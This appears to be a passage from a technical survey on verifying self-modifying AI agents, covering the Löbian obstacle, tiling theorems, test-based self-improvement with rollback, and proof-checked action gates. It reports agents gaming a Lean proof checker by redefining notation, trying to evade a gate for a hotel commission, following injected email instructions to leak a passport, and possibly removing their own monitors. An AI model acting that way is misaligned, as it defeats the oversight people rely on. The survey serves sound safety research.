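Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Let T be a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the assistant takes an action only when T proves that the action keeps the specification. The proposed action is to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster, and then let the successor act on its own.

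| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. T must prove that everything the successor does will keep the specification. | Building the successor is itself an action, so it needs a proof. |
| 2. The proof can't go through the successor's actions one by one. | The assistant doesn't know in advance what a better reasoner will do. |
| 3. T can prove "if the successor does b, then T proves that b keeps the specification". | The assistant knows the successor's rule. |
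| 4. T must also prove "if T proves that b keeps the specification, then b keeps it", for every action b. | Without this, step 3 shows only that a proof exists, not that the action is safe. |
| 5. T then proves that every action keeps the specification, including a Send after a FileRead. | This follows from Löb's theorem. |

Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. To trust the successor's reasoning about every subject, the assistant would need T to prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. T would then prove every statement, including 0 = 1. Limiting the assistant's trust to statements about safe actions doesn't help, as step 5 shows.

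The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that T doesn't prove φ, which means that adding "φ is false" to T can't cause a contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

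A machine can rely on any particular proof that its successor shows it, because it can check every line. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) uses this as the starting point for a puzzle. A machine builds a helper that reasons in the same theory, and the helper reports that it has proved a statement. The machine knows that checking the proof will succeed, but it still has to check it before acting. If the proof is too long to check, the machine can't act.

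### Successors that trust less

The assistant can avoid the obstacle by building a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic plus descriptions of the assistant's tools. T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. T₂ adds the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on.

An assistant that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, because T₃ contains the statement it needs. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The assistant that uses T₀ can't approve a successor of the same kind, so the process stops after three rewrites. Each rewrite also loses some theorems. For example, T₃ proves that T₂ is consistent, but T₂ can't prove this.

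Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would allow 1,000 rewrites, which would last less than three years at one a day. Mathematicians can extend the sequence of theories beyond the whole numbers by using infinite ordinal numbers as labels. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the assistant would still run out of rewrites.

Milawa avoids this problem because it only has to prove that Level 1 could have proved its theorems, not that they are true. The assistant could likewise keep a fixed gate that checks a proof for each of its successor's actions. It then wouldn't need to rely on the successor's reasoning, but the successor would have to wait for the gate before each action.

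### A weaker notion than truth

Weaver adds a symbol □ to the theory, where □A means "A is assertible", or roughly that a perfect justification for A exists. The theory has the axiom "if A, then □A" but not the reverse. The extended theory can then prove, for all statements at once, that whatever it proves is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't turn this into a contradiction, because the theory derives only □A, not A, from the fact that A is provable.

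The designer then adds the box rule, under which □A permits any action that A permits. The machine can now act when it learns that its helper has proved A, without rechecking the proof.

The box rule also covers cases that the machine would miss if the designer simply told it to treat "A is provable" as equivalent to A when deciding whether to act. Suppose the machine has proved only that each A(n) is provable, and needs to know that A(n) holds for every number n. Weaver shows that no consistent theory of this kind always allows that inference, because the theory could then prove its own consistency. With the new symbol, the machine can infer that each A(n) is assertible, and then that "A(n) holds for every n" is assertible, which is enough for it to act.

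This method requires intuitionistic logic for statements that involve □, so the theory can't assume that each of them is either true or false. For example, let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". Weaver's theory proves that L is false without running into a contradiction. If the theory also assumed that L is either assertible or not, it could prove □(0 = 1), and the box rule would then permit every action.

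Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, meaning that its axioms are true, then the extended theory never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency isn't enough, because arithmetic plus the false axiom that arithmetic is contradictory is a consistent theory, yet its extension proves □(0 = 1). The machine can't establish that the original axioms are true, so the safety of the box rule depends on the designer's belief that they are.

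The box rule works for helpers that only prove theorems. Weaver suggests keeping successors in that role, for example by letting a machine rewrite only certain parts of its source code. A successor that acts on its own is much harder to justify, because the machine has to approve all the successor's future judgements in advance.

### Chains that never run out

Weaver says that a draft by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff contains two constructions in which each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, while the agents' power to prove theorems never falls below a level set at the start. He finds both constructions clever but says they have a nonstandard flavour that is probably unavoidable unless the problem itself changes.

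In Weaver's own construction, each agent has a number (κ₁ for the first, κ₂ for the second and so on) that is one more than the next agent's. An agent may act if it can prove that the action makes the goal assertible to the degree given by its number. Degree 2, for example, means "it is assertible that the goal is assertible", and each higher degree adds another "it is assertible that".

The first agent knows that the second will act only after proving that its action makes the goal assertible to degree κ₂. Since whatever the theory proves is assertible, the first agent can conclude that the goal is assertible to degree κ₂ + 1, which is κ₁. This meets the first agent's condition for acting, so it may activate the second. The second can activate the third in the same way.

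Ordinary whole numbers can't go down by one forever without becoming negative. But the theory only specifies how the numbers are related, not the value of κ₁. Any finite part of the list is consistent, because κ₁ could be large enough to satisfy it. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many axioms, so the whole list is consistent too. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number.

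Another weakness of the construction is that it allows an endless series of agents that each activate the next without working on the goal. Before activating the second agent, the first must also prove that the second will do something, but activating a third agent counts as doing something. For the assistant, this would threaten a liveness property such as "every request eventually gets a reply" more than a safety property, since agents that only activate each other never send a message.

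### Expected utility instead of proof

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that choose actions by expected utility instead of requiring a proof. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. A property tiles if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it, so the property repeats from one version of the agent to the next, like tiles on a floor.

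Many decision rules don't tile. Suppose someone who can perfectly predict an agent's choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask the agent for $10. If it lands tails, they give the agent $100 if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of (100 − 10) / 2 = $45, so the agent would want to be one that pays. But if it considers only its present situation, it will refuse once the coin has landed on heads. It would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it pays.

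Demski and colleagues use Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Such an agent pays the $10 and has no reason to rewrite itself.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start. Demski and colleagues assume that an agent's reward depends only on its behavior, not on how it reaches its decisions. Every policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because no powerful agent could work out its response to every possible situation in advance.

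#### Choosing one action at a time

A second version chooses a response to each situation as it comes up, without knowing exactly what it will choose in others. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, it chooses between a green button and a red button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it will press red the other time, the expected value of pressing red is $4 and that of pressing green is $2, so it presses red. It would do better to modify itself so that it always presses green.

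The main theorem excludes such cases. It shows that an agent of this kind never strictly prefers to modify itself if five assumptions hold.

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-change fixes the agent's response to exactly one other situation, and that response isn't another self-change. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Fixing a later response is worth the same as making that choice freely when the time comes. |
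| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects its later choice to be at least as good as the best one it could name now. |
| Action Coordination | The best later choice on its own is also the best one in combination with the agent's present action. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule later. |

Suppose the assistant could force itself now to propose Tuesday when Ann next writes. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth the same as proposing Tuesday freely when the message arrives. That can't be better than the best combination of a present action and a later reply. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the assistant expects to do at least as well as that combination by leaving the later reply to its future self. The last two assumptions ensure that its future self will choose the reply by following the usual rule. The assistant therefore gains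 nothing by forcing the reply.

The result allows self-modification. If a self-change and an ordinary action are equally good, the agent may choose either. The result protects the rule "no Send after FileRead" only if the agent's utility depends on that rule.

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and consider Faith in Joint Argmax a serious weakness. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also requires the agent to calculate probabilities about its own probability calculations, which it can do only to a limited extent. A self-change that fixes one response is also far smaller than a Gödel machine's rewrites.

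#### Errors that shrink on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption about later choices. The proof still works if the agent overestimates or underestimates a later choice, but the conclusion becomes less exact. For example, if leaving the choice open yields at most 0.1 units less than the best choice, no self-change can look more than 0.1 units better than an ordinary action.

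The paper then proves that, for an agent that learns from the rewards it receives, the average advantage of self-modification shrinks to zero under certain conditions. This doesn't rule out serious individual errors. An agent that makes a serious mistake in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on makes only seven in the first million rounds, so its average error goes to zero even though it never stops making mistakes. One of those mistakes could be a self-modification that removes a safeguard.

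One version of the proof assumes that the agent's responses in different situations are statistically independent. Another drops this assumption but guarantees the best result only within a limited set of policies. A third lets the agent find the best policy overall by trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. For the assistant, these combinations would include sending a message after reading a file, unless a shield removed that option first. The agent doesn't have to try irreversible self-changes.

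In all three versions, a self-change can still fix only one response, and the successor is assumed to use the same learning system and beliefs as its predecessor. If the successor had its own learning system, a central part of the proof would have to change. The results therefore don't yet cover an agent that replaces its whole reasoning system.

### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

One argument against its importance is that the designer doesn't have to reason within T. A designer who believes T's axioms are true can conclude that any agent acting only on proofs in T will keep the specification. The designer can then program the assistant to accept any successor that follows this rule, even though the assistant can't prove the rule is safe. This works for any number of rewrites, but no successor can adopt stronger axioms without the designer's approval.

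Another argument is that current self-modifying systems don't rely on proofs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a self-change is an improvement, and reports that practical systems have replaced proof with statistical estimates and benchmark tests. It also describes more immediate problems in these systems. For example, language models often fail to correct their own mistakes, and repeated self-revision tends to stop helping after a few rounds. Removing the Löbian obstacle wouldn't solve either problem.

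Some researchers also prefer to study systems in which one level of the learning algorithm never changes, because useful guarantees about these systems may be easier to prove. Others reply that without understanding what such an algorithm has learned, nobody can rule out that it has produced an agent with its own plans for self-improvement.

Demski and colleagues argue that tiling matters even if designers think they have made self-modification impossible. If an assistant would remove its monitor given the chance, its safety depends on never getting that chance. They see the same problem when people rely on AI systems, because a person can't predict every decision of a more capable system and so needs more general reasons to trust it.

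Trust is still a problem when an agent reasons with probabilities. Faith in Joint Argmax plays much the same role as "if T proves φ, then φ", since both let an agent rely on a later decision without working it out now. Löb's theorem makes the logical version contradictory, but the probabilistic version may be achievable. Demski and colleagues think a realistic result will need a better theory of how agents should reason about calculations they haven't finished.

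For now, the obstacle affects only agents that must prove in advance that they can trust a successor to act freely. A fixed gate avoids it by checking every action, and systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine avoid it by testing their successors instead of proving anything about them.

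## Accepting self-changes on test results and undoing the bad ones

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial. A system without such proofs can make a change, measure the results and undo the change if they are poor. Schmidhuber worked on this approach in the 1990s, before he proposed the Gödel machine.

### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that can modify its own policy. Before each change, the learner saves the old settings on a stack, along with the time and the total reward so far. The success-story algorithm checks the stack now and then, starting with the latest change. A change stays if the learner has earned more reward per unit of time since that change than since the one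 before it. The oldest change is compared with the average reward per unit of time since the start. If a change fails, the algorithm restores the old settings and tests the next change down the stack. It stops at the first change that passes.

Suppose the assistant earns 1 unit of reward for each request it answers, and changes its rules after 10, 20 and 30 hours. By those times it has answered 50, 120 and 220 requests. The algorithm runs a check at 40 hours, when the total is 300.

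| Measured from | Hours | Requests answered | Requests per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 40 | 300 | 7.5 |
| change A (hour 10) | 30 | 250 | 8.3 |
| change B (hour 20) | 20 | 180 | 9.0 |
| change C (hour 30) | 10 | 80 | 8.0 |

C fails because 8.0 is less than 9.0, so the algorithm restores the rules from before C. B passes because 9.0 is more than 8.3, and the check ends. A doesn't need another test because it passed the earlier checks, so mathematically it must still pass whenever B does.

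If the assistant answers only 40 requests in the last ten hours instead of 80, the rates are 6.5 since the start, 7.0 since A, 7.0 since B and 4.0 since C. The algorithm undoes C, and then B because its rate is no higher than A's, even though the assistant answered 10 requests an hour right after B. Every request answered since B counts toward B's rate, because B may have helped make later changes possible. A bad later change or a quiet weekend can therefore lower B's rate.

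Schmidhuber and colleagues point out that the algorithm has only one measurement for each change, since the learner can't repeat the same period. They assume that changes that have helped so far will keep helping until the next check, and they don't guarantee that reward will keep rising. There is also no generally good time to run the check, because a reward may arrive long after the change that led to it.

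In one experiment, a program searched for routes to up to seven goals in a maze. Each time it reached a goal, it made the instructions it had just used more likely. The success-story algorithm reduced the number of changes still in force at the end from 996 to 63, and the program needed less than half as many steps in total. In a variant that restarted its learning whenever the set of goals grew, 61 changes remained instead of 377. The algorithm helped most after the fifth goal, when the program's changes favoured that goal's solution so strongly that they delayed the sixth. Too much time passed without a new reward, so the algorithm undid those changes.

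A proof is complete before a change takes effect, but the success-story algorithm gets its evidence by running the change. If C made the assistant mail the whole team a summary of every file it read, the messages would go out for ten hours before the check, and the check would keep C if the summaries brought in more requests. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber calls the proof-based method theoretically much more powerful. But the success-story algorithm needs no axioms about the environment, so it can be used in environments where nobody could write them.

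### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that in practice nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. For example, a useful-sounding tool for running tests may confuse a coding agent if the tool was designed for a different setup. Their system therefore tests each new version on programming tasks.

The system starts with a single coding agent, a fixed language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, it picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance of being picked. The parent examines the logs of its test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

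Full tests are expensive, so each new agent first attempts 10 tasks. If it shows that it can edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from Python projects, an agent continues to a total of 200 tasks if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a multi-language benchmark, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added more precise editing tools and a way to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks, since the best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks even though that run had not used Polyglot.

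Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded them, and the best agent would never have existed. When Zhang and colleagues ran the system without an archive, so that each agent built on the latest working version, it did worse because a poor change made later improvements harder. An archive also makes undoing a change simpler than a stack does, since the system can return to any earlier version without deleting the later ones.

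Keeping weak agents does little harm here because they run only in a sandbox. Anyone using one of the agents for real work would still have to decide which version to trust. A benchmark score can rise without the improvement the designer intended. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if the benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make an agent less safe with each generation.

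### An agent that writes its own rules

An assistant in daily use can't keep a large archive of weak versions and try them all on its user. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (September 2026) addresses this by using a fixed gate to decide which of the agent's own rules to keep.

An evaluator scores the agent's work after every turn. If a score stays below 0.5 without improving for ten evaluations, or falls more than 0.15 below its best, the harness looks for a specific error, such as a wrong tool call. It then posts a notice, and the agent can respond by writing a rule.

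To test the rule, the harness replays up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two in which something had worked. The rule must meet two conditions:

- The score that the rule is meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one of the failed sessions.
- No score in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more.

Suppose the assistant writes the rule "look in the project folder before answering anything". Its score for completing the task rises from 0.40 to 0.70 in a replay of a failed request, but falls from 0.95 to 0.87 in a replay of a simple question about a meeting. The gate rejects the rule because of the 0.08 fall. If the score had fallen by only 0.04, the gate would have accepted the rule. Every later reply would then be a Send after a FileRead, a change that none of the scores measures.

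#### The 16 matched runs

The researchers ran the same agent with and without the harness on the same tasks in the same order. The 16 pairs of runs covered four language models and four sets of tasks. The average score was higher with the harness in every pair, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. In the largest comparison, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723.

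The rejected rules show more clearly why an agent needs a gate. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate accepted 1,244. Replays accounted for 383 of the rejections. In 211 of these (55%), the rule improved the result on the failure that had prompted it but damaged something that had worked before, so a gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted it. The other 172 rules brought no improvement.

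#### What the gate can miss

The gate probably misses some damage, because it replays at most five sessions and doesn't choose the two successful ones for their relevance to the new rule. Language models also act partly at random, so a change close to 0.05 may be due to chance.

When a replay is impossible, the harness uses a weaker forward trial. It puts the rule into effect and checks whether the failure becomes less common over the next three sessions. If there is no earlier record, it uses a prior failure rate of 100%, so one good session out of three is enough to accept the rule. The forward trial doesn't test whether anything else got worse. About two thirds of the 1,244 acceptances were based on forward trials. On Terminal-Bench, where replays were never possible, the gate rejected no rules.

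The researchers didn't test an agent that accepts its own rules immediately, so the higher scores may come from the rules themselves rather than the gate. They also didn't test an agent that tries to get around the gate.

Rules that pass their tests separately can still do harm together. In one pair of runs, the harness gave the agent an advantage of 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks, but by the last quarter the agent was 0.016 behind, while the number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70. The harness has a second check that tests all active rules together on saved sessions. It reports only a fall of at least 0.05 in a single session, so a small loss spread over many tasks doesn't trigger it.

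#### Weighing gains against losses

Even a single rule that meets both conditions can lower the agent's average score. Suppose the assistant fails on 20% of its tasks, and a new rule raises its score on those by 0.05 but lowers it on the others by 0.04. The gain adds 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 to the average, and the loss subtracts 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a change raises the average score if the gain on failed tasks is greater than the largest loss the gate allows on the rest, with both weighted by share of tasks. If the gate allows an average loss of 0.05 on the 80% of tasks that already succeeded, the average gain on the failed 20% must be more than 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.2 to guarantee a higher average.

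This condition becomes impossible to meet as the agent improves. An agent that fails on 4% of its tasks can add at most 0.04 to its average, even by fixing every failure, which is less than the allowed loss of 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048. The gate must then reject even an improvement that causes no losses. Cai and colleagues show that measuring the actual losses from each change can let the agent improve further, although confirming smaller gains can require more and more tests.

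### How small errors add up

A useless change sometimes passes a test by luck, and the risk grows with each change the system tries. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested agents built on small language models while a second model repeatedly edited their prompts. The agents kept every edit that raised their score on the same 40 problems. When no real improvement was available, they still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these were useless or harmful on fresh problems. The weakest agent's score fell by 4.9 percentage points.

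ZayxShawn's remedy compares the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those that both solve or both fail. It treats each remaining problem as a bet on the new version, starting with a stake of 1. Each problem that only the new version solves multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each that only the old version solves multiplies it by 0.5. The remedy accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss.

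If the new version is no better, wins are no more likely than losses, so the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20, causing the gate to wrongly accept the change, is therefore at most 5%, even if the gate checks the stake after every problem and stops as soon as it is high enough. This limit applies to each change separately, not to the whole run.

Suppose a stricter gate has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each useless change. If the assistant tries 100 useless changes and the errors are independent, the chance that the gate rejects them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that it accepts at least one is about 63%. After 500 useless changes, that chance is more than 99%.

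#### A shrinking error budget

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the error for the whole run. The designer chooses a total δ, such as 5%, and each test may use only part of it. One way to divide the total is to allow the k-th test an error of δ/[k(k + 1)], which gives the first test 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%.

These shares never add up to more than δ, however many tests the system runs, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and neighbouring terms cancel in the sum. After n tests, the total is δ × [1 − 1/(n + 1)], which is 4.95% for 100 tests. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the errors aren't independent, so the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most 5%.

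Later changes need stronger evidence. With the bets from *PACE*, the stake must reach 1 divided by the test's share of the budget.

| Test | Share of a 5% budget | Stake needed | Wins in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 |

The number of wins needed to pass rises slowly, but it can still block all further changes if each test has too few problems. With only 30 problems per test, no change can pass from the 98th test onward. Starting a new budget would allow more changes but would end the original guarantee.

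The guarantee also depends on how the system runs its tests. It has to choose each candidate before drawing the problems used to test it, and rejected candidates also count against the budget. The self-modifying part must not be able to change the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses the same kind of budget but doesn't claim to prove that the whole system is safe. One difficulty is that an accepted change can alter the conditions under which the system evaluates it.

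#### What the budget costs

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which a program adjusted the settings of a numerical method over 40 rounds. When the program accepted any change that did well in a quick test on eight problems, 76.5% of the runs included at least one change that brought no improvement. With the error budget, no run included such a change, and the final success rate was slightly higher, at 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but the tests used about nine times as many comparisons.

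A gate with a fixed 5% error for each test also made no mistakes in this experiment and needed fewer comparisons than the budget did. In other simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%. However, nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, and the program missed more real improvements, so it ended with a lower score. The budget guarantees a limit on error for runs of any length, but a fixed test may give better results in a short run.

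Wu and colleagues also used the method to train an image classifier. The gate accepted the first change, which raised accuracy on separate test images from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second change looked 0.4 percentage points better during development, but it showed no gain on 25,000 newly drawn comparisons, so the gate kept the previous version.

As with the Gödel machine, the guarantee covers only the average, so a change that passes can still cause a rare disaster.

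### What rollback can't restore

If a bad change gets through, the system can restore an earlier version of its rules, code and memory, but this doesn't recall a message or return a payment. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* defines the outside world as all the input and output devices that can't roll back. When the success-story algorithm removes change C, the assistant stops sending summaries, but the team still has the ones it sent in the last ten hours.

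In *Cordon* (2026), a system can therefore undo changes to local files, but it has to delay, audit or compensate for external effects. Compensation means taking another action to offset the first, such as cancelling a booking or asking for a refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that some actions, such as sending an email, have no such remedy, and that compensation becomes harder when several agents' actions overlap.

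A designer can sort actions in advance by how reversible they are. The categories in *Revisable by Design* (2026) include actions that change nothing outside the agent and actions that nobody can reverse at an acceptable cost. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a standard way for tools to label how reversible their actions are. It also cites a warning in the Model Context Protocol specification that such labels are only as trustworthy as their source. A label doesn't help much if the assistant itself wrote the tool and can call any action reversible.

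Restoring the assistant's memory can cause new errors. If it pays an invoice and then goes back to a version from an hour earlier, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes such duplicate effects and recommends linking every external action to the stored records that led to it, so that if a record turns out to be wrong, the system can find the actions it needs to compensate for. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back.

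The monitor for "no Send after FileRead" must not roll back with the rest of the system. Suppose the assistant reads a file, and the system then restores a version from before the read. If this also resets the monitor's bit to "no file read", the monitor will allow the next Send, which violates the specification because the FileRead is still part of the trace.

A bad rule may also have influenced later changes. If the assistant wrote five more rules while the bad one was in force, removing the bad one leaves those five in place. A stack avoids this by undoing every later change too, including any good ones. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing later changes that a bad rule influenced, or on whether the bad influence returns once the agent starts modifying itself again.

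## A fixed gate around an agent that changes

If an agent makes a bad change to itself, undoing the change doesn't recall the messages the agent sent in the meantime. A gate that checks every action before it takes effect can stop such a message, and the gate can stay the same however often the agent changes. In October 2026 two groups presented gates of this kind for agents built on language models. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the agent must supply a proof with each action. In L3M, the agent can write new tools, but they can use only the limited set of powers the agent already has. Neither gate proves anything about how the agent reasons.

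### A contract and a proof for every call

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, imagine a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency built the agent, and the family can't inspect it. Both sides sign a contract in a formal language, with clauses that must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
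- Nobody except the consulate receives the traveller's passport.
- Every hotel the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The contract also lists the agent's tools and what each one can do. If the agent proves that it has confirmed a hotel for all three nights and obtained the visa, the agency receives a 300-euro fee without further approval from the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets this money back.

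The agent runs in a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools. It can choose its next action by any method, but it must submit the tool call with a proof. The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is valid. As in proof-carrying code, the untrusted side has to find the proof.

Ciliberto and colleagues call the statement to be proved an obligation. Let s be a possible state of the contract's records, C(s) mean that all clauses hold in s, and v be what the agent can see. D(i, s, s′) means that, according to the tool's description, a call with input i that starts in s may pass through s′. The obligation is:

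For every active state s that looks like v and satisfies C(s), at least one s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C(s′).

The agent has to consider every state that looks like v, because the contract may hide some information from it, and every state during the call, because a clause must not fail even briefly. The requirement that at least one s′ exists excludes calls that the description doesn't cover. Without it, the agent could "prove" such a call safe because the description lists no results for it.

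### Booking a room for 900 euros

Suppose the agent hasn't booked anything yet and wants to reserve the first night at the Hotel Aurora for at most 900 euros. The contract names an expert to rate hotels, here a language model whose prompt both sides fixed at signing. The model rated the Aurora an 8. In simplified form, the booking tool's description allows two states during the call.

| State | Money committed | Hotel rating | Do the clauses hold? |
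|---|---|---|---|
| The records haven't changed | 0 | no booking yet | yes |
| The records include the booking | 900 | 8 | yes, because 900 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7 |

The passport record stays the same in both. The proof needs only simple arithmetic, which Lean can do automatically, so the Airlock makes the booking. The agent can then spend 500 euros on each of the other nights, for a total of 1,900. If it tried to spend 1,200 on the second night, the total would be 2,100, which would make the obligation false, so no valid proof would exist.

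A simpler gate that allowed at most 600 euros a night would keep the trip within budget, but it would also reject the 900-euro room. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe gate with the same information and tool descriptions can accept a call whose obligation is false. Their gate is therefore as permissive as a safe gate can be, provided the agent finds the proofs.

The agent in their example also tries to cheat by booking the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission but has no rating yet. After the Airlock rejects the call, the agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, and the tool returns the recorded 5. Later, the agent tries to follow emailed instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the commission or recognise the email as an attack, because neither call has a valid proof.

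The agent must not be able to choose the statement it proves. Lean lets users define their own notation, so an agent could redefine the notation in the obligation to make the obligation mean "true". Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have used this trick in a system for submitting Lean proofs. They recommend building the obligation directly in the language of Lean's kernel, where notation has no effect.

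A contract can also include "no Send after FileRead" if its state records whether the assistant has read a file. The assistant can then prove the obligation for a Send only if it can see that it hasn't read a file.

### The compliance theorem and its assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that all clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The argument resembles the one for a loop invariant. The contract starts in a state that satisfies its clauses, and the only operations that can follow are the agent's calls, each of which needs a proof, and control steps, a fixed routine that the Airlock runs between calls. At the start, the Airlock checks a proof that this routine preserves the clauses.

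This theorem is about the contract's records. A second theorem extends it to the family's actual money and passport, but it needs more assumptions.

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker never accepts a false statement. |
| Coverage | The tool descriptions include everything that can happen to the records during a call. |
| Control | The control step starts the contract in a state that satisfies the clauses and preserves them afterwards. |
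| Execution | The Airlock follows its algorithm and runs exactly the call whose proof it checked. |
| Fidelity | The records remain true of the outside world. |
| Adequacy | If the records are true and satisfy the clauses, the family has the protection it wanted. |
| Isolation | The agent can act on the outside world only through the Airlock. |

None of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent, or to stay the same. Even isolation is a property of the sandbox rather than the agent. If the agent had the password to a mailbox that one of its tools reads, it could delete messages while the tool was running, so the tool's description would have to include anything this particular agent might do. If the agent doesn't have the password, the designer can switch it off and work out what the tool may do, and isolation ensures that the result holds for every agent. A successor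 with a new planner, language model or proof search therefore needs no new safety argument.

The agent can write programs inside its sandbox, but those programs can reach the outside world only through the tools in the signed contract. Adding a tool requires describing its effects and checking that the control step still preserves the contract's clauses.

The theorem guarantees that the contract ends on time if the deadline is one of the clauses, because the control step starts closing the contract early enough. The family may still not get its trip, because the agent books nothing if it never finds a proof.

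Ciliberto and colleagues wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean, but they leave open the practical questions of whether contracts capture what people intend, whether agents can find proofs in time, and whether the whole system uses fewer resources than other safeguards. They also want evaluations to count completed tasks, since a gate that rejects everything would prevent every violation but also stop the agent from completing any task.

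### Measurements from a simpler gate

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports some measurements of a gate that doesn't need a proof for each call. The gate's rules are Lean programs that decide directly whether a call may run. For example, one rule requires a customer to have confirmed the exact exchange the agent wants to make. When the designer builds the rules, Lean checks once that the decision procedure matches their formal meaning.

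The researchers tested five language models on customer-service tasks for shops, airlines and phone companies. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, and with it they made none. The share of completed tasks fell from 72.7% to 68.9%, or to 70.9% if the gate explained its refusals.

In a second benchmark, attackers inserted instructions directly into the agents' tasks. The gate reduced these attacks' success rate from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents had read-only permission, and many of the harmless tasks required them to change something. In the phone-company tasks, which required no changes, the gate didn't reduce success.

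*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposed a gate closer to the Airlock. Lean has to prove that a financial agent's trade follows the rules before the trade goes through. Ciliberto and colleagues add an argument about what can happen during and between calls.

### New tools without new powers

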